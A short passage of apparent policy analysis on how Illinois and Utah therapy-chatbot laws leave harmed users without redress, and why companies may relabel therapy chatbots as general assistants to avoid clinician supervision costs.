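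The therapy laws only partly fill this gap. Illinois's penalties may deter companies, but the money goes to the state, not to the person who was harmed. Utah's law calls for a licensed therapist to be involved in developing and reviewing the chatbot, but that therapist never meets the users. If the chatbot goes wrong, the therapist hasn't neglected a client as a counsellor would have, and a company that filed the right policy has a defence under Utah's law.

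A hospital or clinic that offered a chatbot under a named clinician's supervision would give patients someone to complain about. It would also have to pay for the clinician's time, and perhaps for more insurance, so the chatbot would lose some of its price advantage. General assistants don't have these costs. A company that calls its product therapy takes on obligations that it could avoid by selling the same users much the same conversation as general help, so it has a reason to stop using the word.
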